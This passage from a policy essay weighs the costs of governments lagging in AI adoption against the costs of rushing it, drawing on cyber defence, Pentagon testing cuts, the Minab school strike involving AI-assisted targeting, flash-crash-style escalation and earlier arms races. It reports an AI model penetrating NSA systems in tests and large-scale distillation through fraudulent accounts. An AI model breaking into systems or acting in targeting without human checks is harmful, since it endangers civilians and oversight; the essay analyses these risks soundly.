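The early estimates are rough, but China clearly lost a great deal by missing industrialisation. Even France, which did industrialise, fell from more than half of Britain's level of industrialisation per person in 1800 to less than a third in 1860.

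These gaps came from decades of slower growth. Between 1800 and 1860, output per person grew by about 2.3% a year in Britain and 1.3% in France. A country on the same path as Britain, but six months later, would have been only about 1% behind.

Britain started first but did not stay ahead. By 1913 Bairoch's figure was 126 for the United States and 115 for Britain. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, explains such changes with a theory of diffusion. Some technologies, such as electricity, are useful in almost every industry, but they raise a country's productivity only after thousands of businesses have changed how they work. That depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In Ding's account, the United States rose because it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries, although other countries led in much of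 the science.

In Steckler's summary, Ding argues that a state gains a transformative military advantage from its capacity to spread a technology, and that inventing it is not enough. Ding calls the opposite view the "innovation fallacy". On this theory, Schumer is right to worry if American businesses and offices are slow to use AI for many years, but a few months' lag in the quality of the best model would matter much less.

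A state can also benefit from a rival's growth. France was far more productive in 1860 than in 1800, and it could buy British machines. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have weak network effects, meaning that a product gains little from already having many users. A country that enters the market late can therefore still win customers with a cheaper or more reliable product.

### Attackers who use AI

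Criminals and spies do not have to wait for a budget or a change in doctrine, so a new model can help them almost as soon as they get it. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports an alarming account from Senator Mark Warner of what that could mean. Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, had told him that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours in controlled tests.

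This is the best argument for letting the NSA keep Mythos. If the model can break into an intelligence agency, it can probably break into a tax office. An agency that runs the model on its own systems can fix security flaws before an attacker with a similar model finds them. However, Warner's account is second-hand, and a controlled test may give a model advantages that a real attacker would lack.

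The NSA has behaved as if it accepts the argument. In April it was using Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

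The US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, has used Mythos to search government code for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could exploit. Two sources said the search had already found many, according to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters report. They did not say how serious the flaws were. Agencies also need engineers to repair the flaws once they are found.

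Speed matters more in cyber defence than in the other cases. Software companies used to have some time between announcing a flaw and attackers exploiting it. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became A National Security Liability* reports that researchers now find the average gap is negative, so attackers are using flaws before a repair exists. A defender who gets a better model three months late may have been open to attack for those months.

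Fear of attackers can also be a reason to slow down. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Mondaq reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, warned that slower releases would cede ground to China, while others thought the caution was justified. Keeping a powerful model from attackers gives defenders time, so people who worry mainly about attackers may support a delay that those who worry mainly about China oppose.

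### The companies that a government regulates

A government can also fall behind the companies in its own country. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that the American government is adopting AI more slowly than the companies it has to oversee, and that the gap is likely to widen. Vaintrob reports that private employers' job listings were four times more likely to involve AI than public employers' listings, and that the Defense Department held 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. This left little for the civilian agencies that do most of the regulating.

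Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better, while government agencies continue to have old computers, scattered data and low salaries for technical staff. A fixed delay can also produce a growing gap in ability. If AI's capability doubled every year, for example, a government that was always one year behind would always have half of what companies had, but a difference of one unit in the first year would grow to eight units in the fourth.

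Vaintrob expects continued slow adoption to end badly in one of two ways. In the first, the government can no longer do its job. Regulators don't understand what AI companies are doing, the companies in effect regulate themselves, and other powerful groups use AI to influence policy. In the second, a crisis or a sudden change of priorities forces agencies to adopt AI in a rush. They have less time to test systems that are more capable and so more dangerous if they go wrong. The government may also have less bargaining power, because fewer companies sell the best models. Gradual adoption now would give agencies time to learn from small mistakes.

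The second half of this argument depends on what agencies do with the extra time. They will be better prepared for a crisis if they spend it hiring experts and testing systems, but not if they get used to skipping tests. Vaintrob warns that steady adoption could make officials less sensitive to the risks or increase their appetite for automation. The recommendations are therefore for specific measures rather than speed in general, including faster purchasing of already vetted systems, better pay for technical staff, and testing before any high-stakes use.

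Some of the evidence is also out of date. Federal adoption has grown a great deal since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, notably through the Pentagon's AI portal. But drafting memos with a chatbot does not teach an official to judge whether its maker has tested it properly. Vaintrob notes that using more AI can even weaken oversight if the government comes to depend on a few suppliers. For instance, the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. It can do that only because other companies sell similar models.

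### Whether a lead lasts

These fears are more serious if the side that is ahead stays ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI usually won't last. The AI race has no finish line like the Moon landing, though the White House's AI Action Plan compares it to the space race. A country with better military AI has an advantage only until others catch up. To win for good, it would have to use that advantage to conquer its rival or destroy the rival's ability to do AI research. Even then it might not escape retaliation, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that AI could attack.

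Arbel and Tokson also argue that when the leader speeds up, its rival does too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company said little about how it had done this, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Similarly, Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

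This argument is a good reason not to expect a permanent lead, but it doesn't show that leading is worthless. A rival that only copies will always trail the leader by as long as copying takes. Arbel and Tokson reply that copying can lead to invention. Before OpenAI released o1, the American lead rested largely on computing power, which China had trouble buying. Afterwards the contest depended more on algorithms, and Chinese companies could invent their own.

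They also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the finest patterns on computer chips). Both need huge investments, specialised factories and knowledge that engineers learn on the job, whereas AI research spreads through published papers, online access to models and researchers who change employers.

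AI adoption is somewhat like these exceptions, since an army's training and habits are harder to copy than a model. Differences in how well governments use AI may therefore last longer than differences in the models.

Some knowledge about how to use a technology does spread to other states. The American military's LUCAS attack drone is a copy of Iran's Shahed, which Iran and Russia had shown to be effective. Steckler reports that a very small company won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in summer 2025 and that the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But a simple weapon that fits an existing role is easier to copy than a new way of organising an army.

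AI that improves itself could make a lead last. If each improvement made the next one faster, a small head start could grow into a very large lead. Its size would depend on how fast capability grew. If capability doubled every year, a country six months ahead would always have about 1.4 times its rival's capability. If it doubled every month, the same six months would give the country 64 times its rival's capability.

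Arbel and Tokson doubt that such growth would continue for long. New technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and self-improving AI would still need chips, factories and electricity, some of which China may be better at providing. If the leader's growth slows, the state behind it narrows the gap as it reaches the same stage. This is a forecast, and it does not rule out a short period when a few months' lead matters a great deal. But to benefit, a government would have to put the improved systems to use within that period, which few could do.

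### The gap between American and Chinese models

Asia Society's 2026 estimate of the gap between the two countries' best models is two to three months, while Scharre put the American lead at six to twelve months in October 2025. The gap may have shrunk between those dates, or the two estimates may measure different things. Comparisons of publicly available models also leave out those that companies hold back, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which at first went only to a select group. The American lead at the frontier could therefore be larger than public tests suggest, even if ordinary ministries in both countries can get models of about the same quality.

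The gap may be small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because a model could learn to do that from ChatGPT's answers on public websites.

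In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) notes that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

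The disagreement bears on whether the United States can slow down without falling behind. If Chinese companies depend mainly on distillation, they will slow down when American companies do, because they will have fewer new answers from American models to learn from. If they make most of their progress themselves, they could overtake the American companies. The public evidence shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much of China's progress it explains.

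### What slows adoption in practice

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and asks which of them a total war against an equal opponent would remove. The study uses autonomous drones as its main example and draws on Steckler's service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and universities. The last column of this table is Steckler's judgement, because the study does not measure how many months of delay each obstacle adds.

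| Obstacle | Example | Would total war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Partly |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apaches with Shadows until 2025 | Yes, after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of a single type of drone for Replicator | Largely |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Yes, among the first |
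| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, which limits Chinese parts in weapons | Not for batteries, rare earths and older types of chip |
| Testing | A robotic helicopter first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for use until 2019 | It would be faster, but some minimum would remain |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | No, it stays hard however urgent the need |
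| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Only in part |

Steckler wants to keep some of these obstacles. Soldiers won't use equipment they don't trust, so if a military cuts testing to save time, its new systems may go unused. The warship captain chose to wait even though an update was available.

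The war with Iran shows that speeding up one step of a military operation can achieve little when the other steps are slow. An official at the agency that analyses satellite images said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so a capacity of 1,000 would have been enough for the average day. Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes much faster and more numerous, but that this neither led to strategic success nor changed how America fights.

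Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) has the best data on civilian agencies. It combines the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish with federal job listings, official guidance and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41, but five large ones accounted for over half of all uses, and the 11 small ones that reported in 2025 had only 60 in total.

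The lists exclude the Defense Department, and they count uses rather than how much anyone relies on them. Agencies also count differently, since some listed ordinary statistical software as AI. Clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the fivefold growth. Of the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were at or before the pilot stage.

Brookings found that federal agencies lack experts, avoid risk and struggle with rules designed for software that rarely changes. Budgeting starts 18 months before the money becomes available, so officials have to guess which AI they will want by then. Getting approval to survey users about a tool can take six to nine months. Only about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Since the start of 2025, it has advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

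### When a lag of months matters

A gap of two to three months between models is shorter than most of these delays, and much shorter than the Pentagon's wait for new chatbots on its portal. If an army gets a new model three months after its rival but puts it to use in three months instead of the rival's nine, its soldiers will have it three months before the rival's do. For office work, most planning and the economy as a whole, a government gains more from shortening its own delays than from having the newest model.

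Falling months behind hackers can do a state serious damage, because hackers use new tools immediately and attack in peacetime as well as in war. This is the strongest reason for a government to want early access to the best models. It justifies giving those models to the people who find and repair flaws in the government's software, but not rushing AI into military targeting or benefits offices.

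How much a state loses by lagging in weapons and command systems depends on whether a war starts before its army catches up. If officials think there is a 4% chance of a major war each year, a six-month delay in fielding a system means about a 2% chance of having to fight without it. That risk could justify hurrying a system that might decide the war, but probably not one that makes planning slightly faster. The chance of war could be higher if a rival saw the lag and decided to attack while it was ahead.

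For a country already at war, even weeks matter. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Steckler points out that Ukraine can move this quickly because most of its drones are cheap and have human pilots. A Ukrainian soldier told him that if something goes wrong with a drone, "we simply stop using it."

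Regulators and armies at peace usually have more time, but some of what they need takes years to build. A government can buy a model quickly, but it cannot train thousands of drone crews, replace Chinese batteries or build up a staff of AI experts during a crisis. Starting that work a few months late does little harm if the crisis is a decade away, but a government that puts it off every year can end up in the rush that Vaintrob describes.

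## What hurried adoption costs

A government in a hurry may test systems less before using them, hand more decisions to machines, or let events move faster than people can follow. It has strong reasons to protect its own soldiers from the resulting harm, weaker reasons to protect foreign civilians, and hardly any to protect a rival's army. Haste also has ordinary causes, such as budgets and deadlines, that would exist even without rivals.

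### Less testing before use

Skipping a test saves time immediately, while any harm comes later, if at all. This makes tests tempting to cut when a deadline approaches. The system then goes into service with undetected faults, which its users discover.

The clearest military example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members, as Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. One hazard was the vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests for it but ran only 33, which government investigators attributed to "schedule pressures". In April 2000 the vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than "making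 sure we'd done all the testing we could".

Nobody can know whether the other 70 tests would have prevented the crash. The pressure to skip them came from a budget, not a foreign rival, and the crash killed American service members. The United States had every reason to take that harm into account, yet the programme skipped the tests. An official who misses a funding deadline suffers for it straight away, whereas skipping tests may never lead to a crash.

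The Pentagon's slow bureaucracy does not prevent it from skipping important tests. Scharre points out that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

AI needs more testing capacity than older equipment because engineers find it hard to predict how a trained model will fail. A 2019 RAND Corporation assessment, which Scharre quotes, found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". In 2025, the Pentagon made cuts to the office that oversees its weapons tests.

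That office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work, after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that such functions affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly.

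The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts before the cut, probably because it counts different staff, but also gives 30 afterwards. The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Officials dropped some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because they decided the programmes no longer needed oversight.

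The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They thought this made it more likely that soldiers would receive weapons with unrecorded flaws, and they worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Army's new rifle also lost its operational-test oversight, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

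So far, this evidence shows that checks are weaker, but not that a weapon has failed as a result. If a weapon does fail, the soldiers who carry it will probably be the first to suffer.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that officials could waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo it. The review therefore could not have delayed any weapon by then, though more weapons would presumably need one now.

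On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

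Rivalry explains only part of this. Hegseth justified the cuts to the testing office on grounds of speed, but also cited redundancy and an estimated saving of $300 million a year. The evidence that rivalry played a part is stronger for the directive, since the Pentagon's technology chief gave adversaries' capabilities as one of several reasons to update it. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, gave a different reason, saying the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", as Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports.

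### Decisions handed to machines

Armies tend to hand decisions over to software gradually. The software first gathers information and later suggests targets, which a person checks. Because the software works quickly, commanders ask for more targets. Each checker has less time per target and starts to assume the software has caught the errors. A person still makes the decision, but knows less and less about the target.

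If one entry in every 200 in a target database is out of date, staff who process 100 targets a day will come across an outdated entry about once every two days. At 1,000 targets a day, the same number of staff will come across five a day and have a tenth of the time to check each target.

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the best-documented case of something like this. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with unnamed officials who worked on the inquiry.

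The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Planners fed that listing into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, along with other possible targets, and the software recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day.

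The officials said the White House had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target listing that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Hegseth had also made cuts of roughly 90% to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

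AI's share of the blame is disputed. In Bloomberg's report, a Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in that data, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, and pointed to old data that people had entered. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that public reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

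Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but nobody has shown publicly that it did either for the school. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force and that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

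None of this contradicts the officials' account, since a person can approve a target and still rely on software to have checked it. The error also could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials blamed outdated maps and databases. If the unnamed officials are right about Minab, AI contributed by making it possible to produce a very long target list in a very short time, and by giving some staff false confidence in it.

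AI could also have caught the mistake. The school had its own website, and NDTV reports that several targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some. A computer can run such a check very quickly, so the need for speed in battle is a poor explanation for its absence in February.

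The dead were Iranian civilians, whose deaths did not directly harm the American armed forces. Governments still take such deaths into account to some degree, because of the laws of war, public anger and officials' consciences. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The civilian-protection teams were also responsible for making planners consider this harm, so Hegseth made it easier to ignore by cutting them.

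The strike was hurried because the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Competition with China had little direct part in the strike, but it may have contributed indirectly, since it is one reason the Pentagon made Maven so central so quickly.

There is better evidence that rivalry encourages delegation to AI in military plans than in past strikes. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the new text says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

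An army may not need new equipment to remove the human who approves attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and by some measures could count as autonomous weapons. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack. If that step is mainly a matter of policy, commanders could drop it within days once they believed the enemy had done the same.

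### Events too fast to follow

Speed on a battlefield is useful mainly when the enemy is slower. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the country would do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than its own forces could, even if the decisions were bad. If each side responds by automating more, neither gains an advantage, and both end up with forces that act before their leaders understand what is happening.

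Scharre compares this with the stock market, where trading programs have caused "flash crashes", or very sudden falls in price. The best-known happened on 6 May 2010. According to the inquiry by two American regulators, one program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures on a share index, at a speed that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The price fell more than 5% in under five minutes, although each program was doing roughly what its owners had designed it to do.

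An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Regulators soon added similar "circuit breakers" for individual shares. Under the first version, if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes to give people time to find out what was going on.

Military systems could escalate in response to one another in the same way. If two countries each programmed their air defences to go one alert level higher than the other's, a single false reading would send both to the highest level as fast as their sensors could register each change. Neither country could find this fault by testing its own system, because the fault arises only when the two systems interact and neither has the other's software.

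Stopping it would also be harder than stopping a market. A regulator can halt every trader at once, while an army that pauses alone exposes itself to attack. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo a missile strike on a city.

The argument still rests on analogy, because there is no publicly known case of AI systems escalating a war by reacting to each other. Ships and bases already use automatic defences against incoming missiles, but these cover small areas and have a narrow task. Governments also have a strong reason to prevent such escalation, because no leader wants to lose control of an army.

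Such a war would harm both countries and any neighbours caught in it. This is the accident harm in the worked example, where each state counts its own losses and ignores its rival's. Rivalry is also more clearly the cause here than with the V-22 or in Minab, because an army with no opponent would gain little from acting faster than people can judge.

### Whether talk of a race lowers the accepted risk

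People may also come to accept more danger because they believe they are in a race. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is already happening with military AI.

Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to analyse the risks of nuclear power during the Cold War. He thought that engineers should estimate a danger, but that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. That limit is called a risk threshold. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers now use similar thresholds for other critical equipment. The least strict of four standard levels allows a safety system to fail up to one in 10 of the times it is needed, and the strictest allows at most one in 10,000.

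No society has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead relied on claims about a race against China. If losing the race would be a disaster, almost any fault in a system looks tolerable by comparison. Khlaaf and West also argue that companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Companies now apply the term to broad claims about a model, such as that it will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. An official who approves a military system on that basis may believe it has passed a much stricter examination than it has.

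Some argue that hurried adoption harms the country trying to win. Commercial models bring new security weaknesses into military networks, and unreliable ones lead to mistakes in battle. A government that lowers its standards for fear of falling behind could end up with the weaker army.

The evidence for this is mostly a comparison of documents and definitions. Khlaaf and West do not measure how much risk officials accepted before and after the talk of a race began. Hegseth's memorandum, written a few months later, fits their description well, because it ranks the risk of moving slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment and quantifies neither. But Starr's thresholds, which are part of the history Khlaaf and West recount, came out of a real arms race, so a race does not have to lower standards. They say the difference is that elected representatives and regulators helped set the limits then,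 while companies with products to sell are setting them now.

They also refuse to use average human performance as the standard for AI, arguing that machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on a single average, but a less convincing one for leaving people out of the comparison entirely. If software misidentified half as many civilian buildings as tired analysts do, a commander would want to know that before rejecting it.

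### What delay costs

Waiting kills people too, as it did when mine-resistant vehicles reached Iraq and Afghanistan years late. Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change has created a new risk. Legal reviews should take about ten days.

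This is mostly sensible for drone defences at a base. The soldiers there will suffer if a drone gets through and may also suffer if the defence misfires, so a commander who cares about them has reason to weigh both risks fairly, and repeating an identical review protects nobody. The same reasoning is less safe for choosing targets in a foreign city, because delay endangers the commander's own troops while a mistake kills civilians who live there. Even a commander who sincerely weighs both risks may give too little weight to the risk to civilians.

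Armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons that work. They often buy equipment that is heavier or harder to use than civilian versions because it survives rough conditions. Steckler warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers' lives and make soldiers less willing to use AI.

This restraint has limits. Scharre reports that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all service member deaths in that period. Commanders see some accidents as unavoidable in preparing for war, and may accept more of them if they think a rival is about to get ahead. The desire for reliable weapons also does little to protect civilians when a weapon works but the target is wrong, as at Minab, where both missiles hit the site they were aimed at.

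Some of the conflict between speed and safety comes from old methods of testing. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers while it is still planning a purchase, test in small, repeated rounds, and use digital copies of a system to find faults early. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The changes GAO recommended could let the Pentagon field weapons sooner without knowing less about them, but they need skilled testers. The office that oversees testing has about half the civilian posts it had before May 2025.

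## How earlier technology races went

Fear of a rival has often led states to hurry a new technology into service. Historians know how the older races ended, and they can check frightened estimates against the rival's own records. Six questions make these races easier to compare with AI adoption:

- Could each side count what the other had?
- What did it cost to come second?
- How fast did rivals copy the technology?
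- Who suffered from its accidents?
- Did it have civil uses?
- What ended the race?

### Battleships, 1898–1914

In 1898 Germany passed the first of five laws to enlarge its navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would make diplomatic concessions rather than risk a fight. He did not expect the fleet to beat the British navy.

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a naval yearbook, rated it as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. The new design made all older battleships less valuable, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's naval secretary, had decided to match the new ship before its launch, and Germany's first dreadnought entered service less than three years after Britain's.

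Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so Britain could count the hulls in German shipyards. But it had to guess how fast the yards would finish them, and its forecasts were badly wrong. Late in 1908 Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned London that Germany was building an extra battleship. The ship was already planned, but a shipyard in Danzig had asked for the contract early to avoid laying off workers. In March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. The opposition campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain ordered eight new ships instead of four. Germany had only nine dreadnoughts in spring 1912.

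Having the weaker navy would have been far more dangerous for Britain than it was for Germany. By 1900 Britain imported 58% of its calories, so an enemy that controlled the sea could have starved it. Germany relied mainly on its army, and from 1912 it gave the army priority because Russia was rearming. It also offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because it saw no reason to promise neutrality in exchange for a lead it already had.

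The race faded because Germany could not afford both a huge army and a huge fleet. By then it had damaged relations between Germany and Britain, and historians still argue about how much it contributed to the war in 1914. Germany's battleships fought only one major battle in that war, at Jutland in 1916. Its submarines, which Tirpitz had neglected, were a much greater danger to Britain.

The navies' haste contributed to sailors' deaths. Three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland, killing more than 3,000 men. Historians blame this partly on crews keeping explosive charges outside the protected magazines so that they could fire faster.

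### Nuclear weapons and the missile gap

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with help from spies in the American project. American analysts had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

Their next big error was to overestimate Soviet missile strength. After the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that suggested there was no such gap, but he did not want to reveal the flights.

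By mid-1961, estimates of Soviet long-range missile launchers inside the American government ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document published by the US State Department. In September, with better evidence, the agencies cut their official figure from 50–100 to 10–25. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the new estimate, reproduced by the State Department, records a dissent by the Air Force's intelligence chief, who thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force would operate many of the missiles that America bought in response, so it stood to gain from a high figure. The Soviets probably had four launchers at the time, while the United States had 57.

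The analysts had assumed that the Soviets were building their first missile at a steady pace. They now concluded that Soviet leaders had found it too cumbersome and had decided to build only a few while waiting for a better one. American officials had wrongly believed that the Soviets were racing. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience that satellite photographs had shown how far off the guesses were, and that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

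By then the Soviet build-up was real. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as they had previously overestimated it, because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. A later American estimate, in a copy held by the online archive The Black Vault, put the Soviet force at 1,527 launchers in October 1972. The United States had stopped at 1,054. America's response to a missile gap that did not exist had probably helped to create this Soviet lead, although Soviet leaders had other motives, such as their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

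The United States suffered little visible harm from falling behind the Soviet Union in launchers. It had more warheads, and each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. China managed for decades with a few hundred warheads or fewer, when the two larger powers had tens of thousands. But having no bomb was very different from having fewer than a rival. Japan had none in August 1945, when American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

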